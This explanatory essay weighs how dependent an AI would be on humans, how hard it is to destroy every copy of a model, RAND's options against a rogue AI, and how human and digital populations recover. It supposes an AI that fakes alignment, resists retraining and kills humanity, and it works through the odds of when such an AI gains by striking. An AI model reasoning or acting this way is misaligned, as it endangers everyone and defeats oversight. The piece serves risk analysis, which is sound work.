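Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied in a post that the AI would probably lose as well. It called killing everyone in a society like today's "suicide" for the AI, because the power stations would stop, the chips would wear out and nobody would make new ones.

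An AI might believe that it could do all this work itself. AI Impacts answers that it would have to practise to be sure, since even a robot with perfect hands would need to learn the particular skills. If it didn't practise, its future would depend on untested skills. If it did, people would have a good chance of noticing, because a private chip industry is much harder to hide than an intention. The AI could also try to persuade or force the experts to help, but there are many of them, in many countries.

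The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power and kill people, but AI Impacts admits that it might still do so, just as some people commit murder before killing themselves. *One does not simply replace the humans* makes a similar case and emphasises how long it would take an AI to replace people. An AI that pretended to be aligned could get people to build its robots and factories, but it would need to control every stage from silicon mining to final assembly.

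Critics reply that the AI wouldn't need a whole economy on the day people died. One human-level AI, running on a computer with its own solar panels and controlling two crude robots, could search houses and abandoned data centres for chips. Each chip it connected to power might run another copy. The robots could build more robots from car parts and repair one another. Solar panels often last 25 to 30 years, so the AIs would have decades to learn how to make chips. They could also use simpler methods than TSMC's, such as drawing very fine patterns on silicon with electron beams. The machines for this are less complicated, but they work so slowly that the AIs might need enormous numbers of them.

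A grid collapse, which Una's estimate suggests would come within days, would be a serious problem for an AI that runs in a large data centre, because it can't scavenge anything without power. The problem doesn't apply to an AI that has prepared its own supply. Sixteen chips drawing 700 watts each, enough to run a copy of Kimi K3 if they have sufficient memory, would need about 11 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place averages about 80 watts over day and night, so the chips would need about 140 panels, roughly as many as seven or eight houses might carry. The AI would also need batteries and some extra power for cooling and the robots.

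Power is a smaller obstacle than physical work. Most home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, so a robot would have to rewire them. Robots made from scrap might be clumsier than the ones that built them, and each generation could be worse than the last. If controlling one robot took thousands of chips, the salvaged hardware might run out before the AIs could make more. A small group of robots could also lose everything in a fire or a flood. It is plausible that some AI could survive for years without people by scavenging, but much less certain that it could ever make a new chip.

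An AI that can wait would usually do better to become self-sufficient before killing everyone. Suppose it thinks it has a 60% chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and a 90% chance of remaining free until its own industry is ready. If it cares only about long-term survival, it should wait. If its developers are about to retrain it, and its chance of remaining free falls to 30%, killing everyone now becomes more attractive. Dependence on people therefore deters an AI less when it expects to lose its freedom soon.

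### How long the dependence could last

Robots could eventually end AI's dependence on people, but people will always need air and food. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI's dependence will last ten years or fifty, but both periods are short compared with the future Christiano's argument covers.

Being useful to AI may stop protecting most people even before AI can do without human workers entirely. Today a plague that killed most of humanity would probably disable most digital agents too, but that becomes less true with each job that robots take over. Cotra worries about the stage at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, because a small group of volunteers or captives could then be enough. An AI that needed 10,000 technicians would have a practical reason to keep them alive, with clean air and food, but no such reason to protect the other eight billion people.

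## How hard it is to destroy every copy of a digital agent

Anyone who wants to destroy a digital agent for good has to find every copy of its weights, and whoever holds one copy can make another in minutes. Under the redundancy formula, once the copies are spread across more than a few dozen sites, the main danger is a cause of failure that all the sites share. Drones and a fire have recently destroyed large amounts of data at two cloud operators, one of which had built its sites to back each other up.

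### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company, groups its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites that can take over from one another. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that a region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so data can pass between them with very little delay.

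On 1 March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, drones struck a data centre in one of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, the fire department cut off the mains power and the backup generators. AWS's main storage service kept working because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of any one zone. Hours later, a second zone went down. Webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026) reports that customers' attempts to store and retrieve data then failed at high rates.

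Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. DroneXL (2026) counted 110 affected services across the two regions, 25 of them fully disrupted. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. The third zone in the UAE kept running, but some services there still had problems because they relied on the damaged zones (W.Media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, 2026).

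AWS's design works well against accidents. Two sites dozens of kilometres apart are unlikely to catch fire by chance on the same day, but a single drone campaign can easily reach both. The sites that Iran hit also shared an owner, Amazon. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked the company for supporting the American military. The fences and guards at a data centre are meant to stop intruders. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that the buildings are too big to hide easily.

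Laws also confined some copies to one country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that many banks, hospitals and public agencies must keep their data inside their own country, so they could not legally move it to a working region abroad and had to wait. Three large banks in the UAE reported serious outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery service Careem went down.

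AWS warned in early March that recovery would be "prolonged" and later told customers it would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to burn. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

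Most customers nevertheless kept their data. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers in the UAE had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying whatever they could still reach. Someone running an AI agent in Bahrain could have done the same by loading its weights onto chips in Europe, losing only the history stored solely in Bahrain.

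The strikes damaged two regions out of 39, so they are weak evidence of what an enemy able to attack everywhere could do. The Stack describes them as apparently the first physical attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. Nobody has yet seen a campaign against many regions at once.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for the South Korean government. The fire burned 384 battery packs and took down 96 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. In all, 647 systems stopped. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) reports that the postal service and the emergency telephone line were among the services affected.

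The fire took down 96 systems, 95 of which had backups. The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept 858 terabytes of work files. Lee writes that about 750,000 officials lost files, although other reports put the number of users at about 191,000. An official told the Korean press that G-Drive was too large to back up.

Model weights are much easier to back up. G-Drive held about 550 times as much data as the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3. But the histories of a large digital population could take up as much space as G-Drive's data did. If each of 100 million agents kept ten megabytes of text, the total would be about 1,000 terabytes, and it would change constantly. An operator short of storage might sensibly back up the weights and leave many of the histories without a backup.

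Having a backup did not keep a system running. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server that could take over immediately, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. For 95 of those 96, the government still had data but had lost the machines that used it. Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* explains that a "twin" cloud at another site could have kept the services running. A twin requires a second set of computers that may do little work in normal times, which costs much more than storing a second set of files.

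### One flaw in every copy

Chan points out that earlier software failures at AWS caused outages around the world, while the drones caused local ones. Distance doesn't protect copies from a bug they all contain. An input that crashes a program on one computer will usually crash it on any other computer set up the same way, and an attack that works on one will usually work on the others. An expert may need months to find a flaw, but using it against each additional machine takes very little extra work.

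On 19 July 2024, for example, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of only 20, which crashed it. Because the software ran deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents.

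Deleting one file fixed a crashed computer, but many could no longer start properly, so technicians had to go to them one by one. About ten days later, CrowdStrike said that roughly 99% of its usual number of Windows machines were online again. The update didn't crash computers running macOS or Linux, or Windows machines that were switched off while it was available.

Copies of an AI model share another kind of flaw. Text that tricks one copy into ignoring its instructions will often work on the others, because they all have the same weights. An attacker may need several tries, since a model's output is partly random. If the model is openly published, anyone can download it and look for such text in private.

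Stopping or misdirecting every running copy of an agent is much easier than erasing every stored copy. The CrowdStrike crash, for example, left the data on the disks intact. Malicious software can delete data, but only on machines it can reach, so it can't erase an unplugged disk in a cupboard. But the copy on that disk has the same flaw as the copies that failed, so restarting the agent from it is safe only after someone has repaired the flaw or blocked the attack.

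People are not copies of one another. Two unrelated people differ at roughly one in every thousand letters of their DNA, or several million letters in total. Some of the most variable human genes build the proteins that display fragments of invading microbes to immune cells. Researchers have catalogued tens of thousands of versions of these genes, of which each person inherits only a handful. Different versions produce proteins that display different fragments, so a virus that one person's immune system misses may provoke a strong response in another person.

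Because of this variety, a disease seldom affects everyone equally, though variety would help much less against mirror bacteria. If 1% of people could resist an otherwise lethal infection, as some can resist HIV, 80 million would survive it. Agents that use the same model weights all share any flaw in those weights, so there is no similar minority that would be protected.

Digital agents as a whole are more varied than the agents of any one model, because different companies train different models. A trick that works on one model may fail on another. Operators can also spread a repair as quickly as a flaw, because every connected machine can download the corrected program. No one can copy a resistant person's genes into everyone else, and even a good vaccine has to be given to each person separately. Shared software is therefore most dangerous when a flaw acts faster than engineers can respond,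 or when it disables the machines that would have received the repair.

### RAND's options against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines ways to stop an AI outside human control. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction, supposed that the AI had spread around the world or soon would, was about to cause a catastrophe, and could keep going without human maintenance. He then considered three responses that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and special software to fight the AI.

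A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making them give off a short, powerful burst of radio waves. This electromagnetic pulse creates a sudden voltage in wires on the ground. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, which *How to kill a rogue AI* also describes. The pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

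At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That can put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic parts connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. A slower part of the pulse can also damage power grids, whose lines run for hundreds of kilometres.

The pulse is strong over only a fairly small area. To produce the peak strength at ground level, the weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse might then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area a little larger than Portugal, would get more than three-quarters of the peak strength.

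The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it at that strength would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

Vermeer offers this as an extreme example, and the tenth is an assumption. An attacker who knew where the important data centres were would need far fewer weapons, but one who had to search every inhabited place might need more. The explosions would also have to come one after another, because each disturbs the upper atmosphere and nobody knows how long it takes to settle.

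Buildings weaken the pulse further. A windowless building with metal walls provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field inside to a tenth, so the centimetre of wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount, and many modern devices have some defence against static electricity that would also help. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded by their design. He concludes that nobody could know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

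The pulse might harm people more reliably than it would harm the AI. A long grid failure would stop water pumps and hospitals, and people would lose the computers and communications they need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the launch for a first strike and fire back. If the AI recovered from backups, people would have done themselves severe damage and gained very little. Vermeer suggests that if the authorities know which machines the AI is using, they would probably do better to cut power to the data centres or region where those machines are.

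Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has no single off switch. Vermeer cites more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Large companies also have private links that bypass the public exchanges. Physically disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between countries. Vermeer considers this impossible to do quickly enough to help.

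Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might be a quicker way to shut down the internet. But the United States would have to control many organisations at once, a lot of them abroad, and the result could be partial or temporary. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and destroy the existing copies without the internet, while payments, emergency services and much of industry were failing.

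Vermeer's remaining option is to release software against the AI. One version would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needed, and another would find and remove the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other two responses, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are speculative and might themselves get out of control. Restricting such a tool enough to keep it safe could make it too weak to defeat the AI. However, its makers could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to use whatever computing power it could get.

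He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, even if governments accept great harm to their own people. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one begins. Cooperation could change his result considerably, because he considered only what one country could do in a hurry. Many governments acting together could cut power to many data centres on the same day.

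Vermeer's conclusion also depends on his assumption that the AI can maintain itself, but today's agents still need people to run the grid. His pessimism therefore applies much more to a future AI that has already spread and has its own robots than to a model that runs in a few buildings whose owners want to switch it off.

### Erasing the files or stopping the machines

Erasing every copy of an openly published model is nearly impossible. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded Kimi K3, and a worldwide search has a 99.9% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the rest. About ten copies would probably survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.005%. The searchers could never be sure they had finished, because the real number of downloads is unknown.

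A company that keeps its weights secret has good reason to limit the number of copies, because each one could be stolen. The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be easier to erase completely than weaker models that anyone can download. Their owners could delete them, but an enemy would first have to find every copy. A single past theft could also have left a copy that even the owner doesn't know about.

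The capacity to run agents is a much easier target than the files. A file can sit on a drive in a drawer, but running millions of agents requires data centres that are visible from the air. If the world's chips could run 100 million agents, destroying 99% of the chips would leave enough to run a million. Vermeer left strikes on data centres and power stations out of his analysis because they seemed hard to carry out worldwide. That is a good reason to doubt that strikes could stop every copy, but they could still remove most of an AI's ability to act.

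Unlike a disease, the damage from bombing one data centre does not spread to others, so the attacker has to pay for every strike. Malicious software can spread, but it usually leaves the chips working.

People who attacked an AI's hardware would also harm themselves, because they rely on much of the same equipment. The drones that hit AWS data centres stopped bank payments and food deliveries in the UAE, and a campaign against most of the world's data centres would do the same almost everywhere.

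## How long human populations and digital agents take to recover

Ten thousand survivors would have to multiply 800,000-fold to restore a population of eight billion. This would take about 690 years at 2% annual growth, or about 460 years at 3%. A single copy of a model's weights could become 800,000 copies in about nine hours if everyone who received the file had enough storage and a fast connection to pass it on. However, there wouldn't be enough chips and electricity to run most of those copies.

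### Regrowing a human population

If a population grows by a fixed share r each year, the time it takes to get from S survivors to a target size T is

t = ln(T/S) / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the approximate number of years needed to reach eight billion.

| Survivors | Growth of 1% a year | 2% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 460 | 230 | 160 |
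| 800,000 | 930 | 470 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 1,370 | 690 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 540 |

The growth rate affects recovery time more than the number of survivors does. Starting with 800,000 people instead of 10,000 shortens the recovery to eight billion by about 220 years at 2% annual growth, while slowing growth from 2% to 1% doubles the recovery time. Recovery might not require eight billion people. At 2% a year, 10,000 people would become a billion, roughly the world's population in 1800, after about 580 years.

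Human biology keeps population growth slow. A pregnancy lasts nine months and usually produces one baby, who needs at least 15 years to grow up, and women seldom have children after their mid-forties. If a generation lasts 27 years, women must average 3.4 children who survive to adulthood for the population to grow 2% a year, and 4.4 for it to grow 3%. In many societies before modern medicine, about half of all children died before growing up. At that death rate, women would need to average about seven births for 2% growth and nine for 3%.

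The world's population has grown by 2% a year only briefly, around the 1960s, when child deaths had fallen faster than family sizes. Between 1000 and 1500 it grew by about 0.1% a year, and at that rate 10,000 people would need some 13,600 years to become eight billion. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America where families commonly had ten children, grew by about 4% a year between 1880 and 1950, one of the fastest rates on record. Even at that rate, growing from 10,000 to eight billion would take almost 350 years, and survivors from countries where most women now have one or two children might not want such large families.

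Children also have to learn how to live where they are. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 explorers were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have some time to learn, since they could live on stored food and drive abandoned cars until the fuel went bad, after about five years for petrol and ten for diesel. Many might already be farmers. But a community that needs nearly everyone in the fields can't train many engineers, so its population could recover long before its industry did.

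### Three historical recoveries

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the years after 1347. The survivors had more land each, and their tools, animals and churches were intact, but Europe still took roughly 150 years or more to regain its earlier population. England had nearly five million people in 1348 and only about two million a century later, and it probably didn't return to five million until the 1600s. One reason is that the plague kept coming back, which a formula with a constant growth rate doesn't account for.

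Pitcairn Island recovered much faster. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with about 18 Polynesian men and women. Within ten years, all but one of the men were dead, most of them murdered. Yet the island had 193 people by 1856, an average growth of 3% a year over 66 years. A few newcomers and passing ships helped, and the islanders had a mild climate and no major epidemics.

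Rodriguez also cites research that traces today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population grew by roughly 1.3% to 1.7% a year through persecution and plague. The descendants have high rates of several inherited diseases, but the small number of founders did not stop the population from growing. Unlike survivors of a global catastrophe, however, the community lived among millions of other Europeans and could buy food and tools from them.

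### How few people are enough

Estimates of the minimum viable population for humans range from about a hundred to many thousands. They differ largely because some concern inbreeding, some the ability to adapt over many generations, and others the chance that a small group will have bad luck.

Geneticists often start from the "50/500 rule", under which a population needs at least 50 individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long term. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* explains that these numbers refer to effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, everybody has the same chance of leaving children. A population with an effective size of N loses about 1/(2N) of its variety each generation, or 1% at 50 and 0.1%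 at 500.

Real populations must be larger than their effective size, because they include children, old people and adults who never become parents. The Conversation converts an effective size of 50 into 250 to 500 people, and 500 into 2,500 to 5,000. Some geneticists want to double both thresholds, which would also double these head counts. But a population that falls below a threshold won't necessarily die out. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* found that the expanding otter population of England and Wales has an effective size clearly below 500. Fast growth also helps, because a large population loses little genetic variety.

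Ecologists address extinction more directly by estimating the minimum viable population. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to Mark Shaffer, who in 1981 defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Shaffer chose both numbers arbitrarily, and later researchers more often used a 95% chance of lasting 50 to 100 years, which a smaller population can meet. By 2011 some conservationists were recommending at least 5,000 adults for any species. Flather and colleagues reworked the data behind one such recommendation, which covered 102 species, and found plausible minimums from 425 to 54,712. For 60% of the species, the plausible range didn't include 5,000.

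Defenders of the concept replied in *Minimum viable population size* (2011) that the variation is real but that ignoring the number would be unwise. Both sides can be right, because a rough minimum is a useful warning to someone protecting a species even though it can't show whether a particular group of survivors is safe.

The lowest estimate for humans comes from a study of interstellar travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated 6,300 years in a sealed community with room for 500 people. A disaster struck 30% of the population in year 2500 of the voyage. Each year the program counted the people and allowed or stopped further births, and it could forbid relatives to have children together. With 98 founders, the community survived in every run. With 25 couples and a total ban on inbreeding, it died out about half the time.

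The rules about having children mattered more than the size of the starting population. When Marin and Beluffi instead allowed an average of two children per woman throughout, with births only between the ages of 35 and 40, a community of 150 died out after a tenth of the voyage. Another of 14,000 lasted only until about year 1300 of the voyage. Some people were infertile and others died young, so two children per woman were too few to replace the parents, and even a large population with plenty of genetic variety would eventually die out.

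Marin told Euronews (2018) that the same program could assess survivors of a catastrophe on Earth. But the anthropologist Cameron Smith, who had proposed the figure of 14,000, objected that a genetic minimum "doesn't deal with real-world concerns". Survivors might refuse to let a committee choose their partners, and they could quarrel, move away or starve in a bad winter. The figure of 98 is therefore best read as what a small group could manage under strict planning.

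The settlement of Sahul, the continent that then joined Australia to New Guinea, is a more realistic case. People reached it at least 50,000 years ago. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* (Bird, Condie and colleagues, 2019) cites a model in which at least 1,300 founders were needed to avoid extinction. According to a later model, in *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, their descendants may have spread across the whole continent in 4,370 to 5,600 years. Unlike most people today, these settlers were skilled foragers who did not need industry.

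Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, lower than the few thousand that Vermeer suggested in Scientific American. She thinks the point below which extinction becomes more likely than not is much higher, somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, because the survivors would be scattered. Ten thousand people spread over the world in groups of ten would form a thousand groups, each too small to last unless it found others. By this estimate, the 10,000 survivors in the opening example would probably die out, and the 690 years apply only if they don't. Rodriguez spent only about an hour on some of the questions behind this judgement, so it is rough.

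Rodriguez also shows how much the chance of extinction depends on how survivors are grouped. If eight million survivors live in separate groups, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000 with 800 groups of 10,000, but 92% with eight groups of a million. This doesn't mean that small groups are safer, because, as she points out, a group of a million is much less likely to die out than a group of 10,000. After an attack, a common cause could also destroy all the groups together.

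### Frozen embryos and artificial wombs

A bank of frozen embryos could reduce the number of survivors needed for genetic diversity. *HERITAGE* (2017), which introduced the program that Marin and Beluffi used, recommends sending frozen sperm, eggs and embryos with a small crew so that the first settlers are genetically healthy. On Earth, 50 women with access to embryos from thousands of unrelated couples could have children who are far more genetically diverse than their own group could produce. Embryos can also survive decades of storage, and in 2025 a baby was born in Ohio from one frozen for more than 30 years.

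Frozen embryos would do little to speed up population growth, because each still needs a womb for nine months. They also need liquid nitrogen, which evaporates, so somebody has to refill the tanks every few weeks or months. A catastrophe that destroyed the power supply would probably destroy most of the embryos soon afterwards.

Artificial wombs could remove the limit on births. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, which replaces only the end of a pregnancy. No one is publicly known to have grown a human from embryo to birth outside the body. If this became possible, the next limit would be the number of adults available to feed and teach the children. If each generation raised five times its own number of children, and generations were 20 years apart, ten thousand people would become eight billion in about 170 years. That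 is much faster than any known population has grown, but still slow compared with a digital recovery.

Robots that could raise children would loosen that limit too. An aligned AI with such robots, artificial wombs and a supply of embryos might even restart the human species after extinction, though it would not bring back the people who had died. The children would know about earlier people only from records and the machines that raised them.

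### Restoring digital agents

A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a two-terabyte weight file in about 27 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. At that precision, two terabytes would hold a model with four trillion parameters, which is larger than Kimi K3. The disk may be slower than the link, since an ordinary hard disk reads about 250 megabytes a second and would need more than two hours to read the file.

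The number of files can double every 27 minutes, but the surviving chips limit how many copies can run. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory for every token, though one read can serve many users at once, up to a point. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips running Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of Kimi K3. When each user supplied 8,000 tokens of text, total output rose until about 870 users were sharing the rack, and after that extra users only slowed everyone down. With 25,000 tokens each, the limit fell to about 130. Agents with long histories therefore need more hardware than agents that have just started work.

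Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replays recorded programming jobs and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA, whose chips led the results, reports that its GB300 system serves 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, compared with 1.4 and 2,600 for the older H200. The power measurement leaves out cooling and networking, so a real data centre would support fewer agents per megawatt.

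If 1,000 GB300 racks with 72 chips each survived a war, they could run about 4.1 million such agents on about 67 megawatts. The same number of H200 chips could run only about 100,000 agents. An attacker who destroyed the newest chips but missed the older ones would reduce the digital population far more than the number of chips destroyed would suggest.

In 2022, forecasters estimated how many copies of an AI could run on the hardware used to train it. They reasoned that training the first human-level AI might take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running a copy might take 10¹⁴ a second. The same amount of computing could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Both inputs were guesses, and the estimate ignored memory, which often limits real systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a lower figure.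 He expects that clusters of about 2027 could run millions of copies of the model they had trained, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. On either estimate, a developer that kept its model's weights and its training cluster could have millions of copies working within hours or days.

Replacing destroyed chips takes much longer. The 4.6-fold annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* means roughly 78% of the capacity to run agents in November 2026 came from chips sold during the previous year. If an attack destroyed every data centre but spared the chip plants and their suppliers, about a year of production at that year's rate could replace three-quarters of the lost capacity. Owners would also have to rebuild the data centres and their power connections, which could easily take longer than making the chips.

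Losing the chip plants would add years to the recovery. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. An advanced chip then spends three months or more on the production line. For both plants, TSMC could buy machines and chemicals from a working global industry and bring experienced staff from Taiwan, so these build times show how fast a company can add one plant to that industry but are little guide to how long replacing the whole industry would take.

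### What a backup saves

Nobody can restore a dead person's memories or character, although letters, photographs and friends' memories preserve fragments. A backup can restore an agent's history almost at once, since ten megabytes of text would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in less than a hundredth of a second.

If software saves an agent's history every hour and the agent fails at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average. With daily backups, it loses 12 hours. The agent may also repeat an action it took just before the failure, such as paying a bill, because the restored history ends before the first payment.

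Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a broader contrast in 2022 between mortal and immortal computation. Digital computers follow the same instructions in the same way, so learned weights will work on any machine that can run the program. Hinton calls what the model has learned immortal because it can survive the loss of the machine. A brain learns to use its own particular cells and connections, and another brain's connection strengths would be useless to it. What it has learned is mortal because it is lost when the brain dies.

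People can pass on knowledge only by showing and explaining. Hinton has estimated that a sentence conveys about 100 bits. At one sentence every five seconds, speaking 16 trillion bits would take about 25,000 years. This overstates how long teaching takes, because a good explanation lets the listener work out much more than it contains, but it helps show why copying weights is so much faster than education.

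Digital agents can be restored on new hardware because billions of transistors are made to behave identically. This takes more power than letting each circuit use its own quirks. A human brain, by comparison, runs on about 20 watts. Hinton suggested that engineers might one day build cheap, efficient machines that learn to use their own imperfections. An AI on such a machine would be as mortal as a person, because what it learned would depend on that particular hardware. Its owners would have to choose between lower running costs and the ability to restore it, at least until they found a way to transfer what it had learned.

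### Recovery without an industry

Digital agents recover faster than humans only if the hardware they need is intact. With spare chips and power, an operator can restore an agent in less time than a hospital needs to treat a broken leg. Without them, the agent's stored file may decay before anyone rebuilds the chip industry. A hard disk typically works for five to ten years, and good magnetic tape may keep its data for about 30 years. If 10,000 people needed centuries to regrow their population and relearn how to make chips, every copy on ordinary storage would decay before they finished unless people kept recopying it.

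Microsoft has written data into glass plates that it expects to last for thousands of years. If a society in the distant future found a model stored on one, it would need a way to read the plate, a description of the model's calculations, computers powerful enough to run it and a reason to restore it.

A self-sufficient AI would not have to wait for people if enough of its own industry survived. If its robots, power stations and factories doubled in number every year, they would grow 800,000-fold in about 20 years. Nobody has built an industry that can do this, and the whole supply chain, from mines to chip plants, would have to double too.

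## Protecting people on Earth

Preventing deaths helps a population that needs centuries to regrow much more than aid afterwards does. But defending against disease seems to cost far more than attacking with it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie gave 80,000 Hours the example of smallpox. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of vaccine for over $1 billion. A researcher later made horsepox, a closely related virus, for about $100,000. The defender therefore spent 10,000 times as much as an attacker might need, or 1,000 times as much if hiring experts and evading suppliers' checks raised the attacker's cost tenfold.

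Biology is offence-dominant in the sense that attacking is cheaper than defending. Snyder-Beattie separately asks whether defenders who are willing to pay can protect most people. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker who infects the first person may well kill them, but the defender can block the way to the other nine. Germs can't pass through walls, and they are so small that heat, ultraviolet light and many chemicals destroy them. He concludes that the defender can win, and that the cheapest defences are physical barriers that work against any germ, including unidentified ones.

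His plan has four pillars: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatment. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running while scientists look for a treatment. He thinks the plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, and that a crash programme could put it in place in about two and a half years.

### Respirators

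The main piece of equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a flexible mask, often made of silicone, that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie gives it a protection factor of about 100, meaning the wearer breathes in about 1% of the particles in the surrounding air. Some models also filter exhaled breath. If two people wear these models, they reduce the transfer of particles between them by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), and he thinks even measles could not spread between them. The filters last about six months in constant use, and he says current tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years.

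American workplace rules are more cautious. They assign a half-face respirator a protection factor of only 10, even when the employer trains workers and checks the fit, because masks leak when people talk and move. The wearer must still score 100 in the fit test. Snyder-Beattie's figure therefore looks reasonable for a well-fitted mask, but optimistic for millions of people putting one on for the first time in an emergency. He says the model he demonstrated fits 90% of faces without training, though it won't seal over a beard.

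Taking the mask off matters even more. If someone wears a mask with protection factor F for a share w of their time in contaminated air, they breathe in

(1 − w) + w/F

of what they would have breathed without it. The table turns this into an average protection factor.

| Time without the mask in contaminated air | Mask with a factor of 100 | Mask with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
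| 1% (about 15 minutes a day) | 50 | 9 |
| 10% (2.4 hours a day) | 9 | 5 |
| One-third (a night's sleep) | 3 | 2.5 |

People who refuse masks altogether can keep an epidemic going among themselves. If masks protected their wearers almost perfectly and everybody mixed at random, a disease that starts with three new infections per case would stop spreading only once more than two-thirds of people wore them. For measles, which can cause up to 18 new infections per case, the share would be about 94%.

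Many people wore masks badly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Snyder-Beattie expects them to try much harder against a disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it. Discomfort would still be a problem. He admits these masks muffle speech and collect moisture, and he had not yet worn one for a full working week. At a workshop on protecting farm workers from bird flu, one speaker called heat stress a substantial barrier to wearing tight respirators while milking cows (National Academies, *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings*, 2026).

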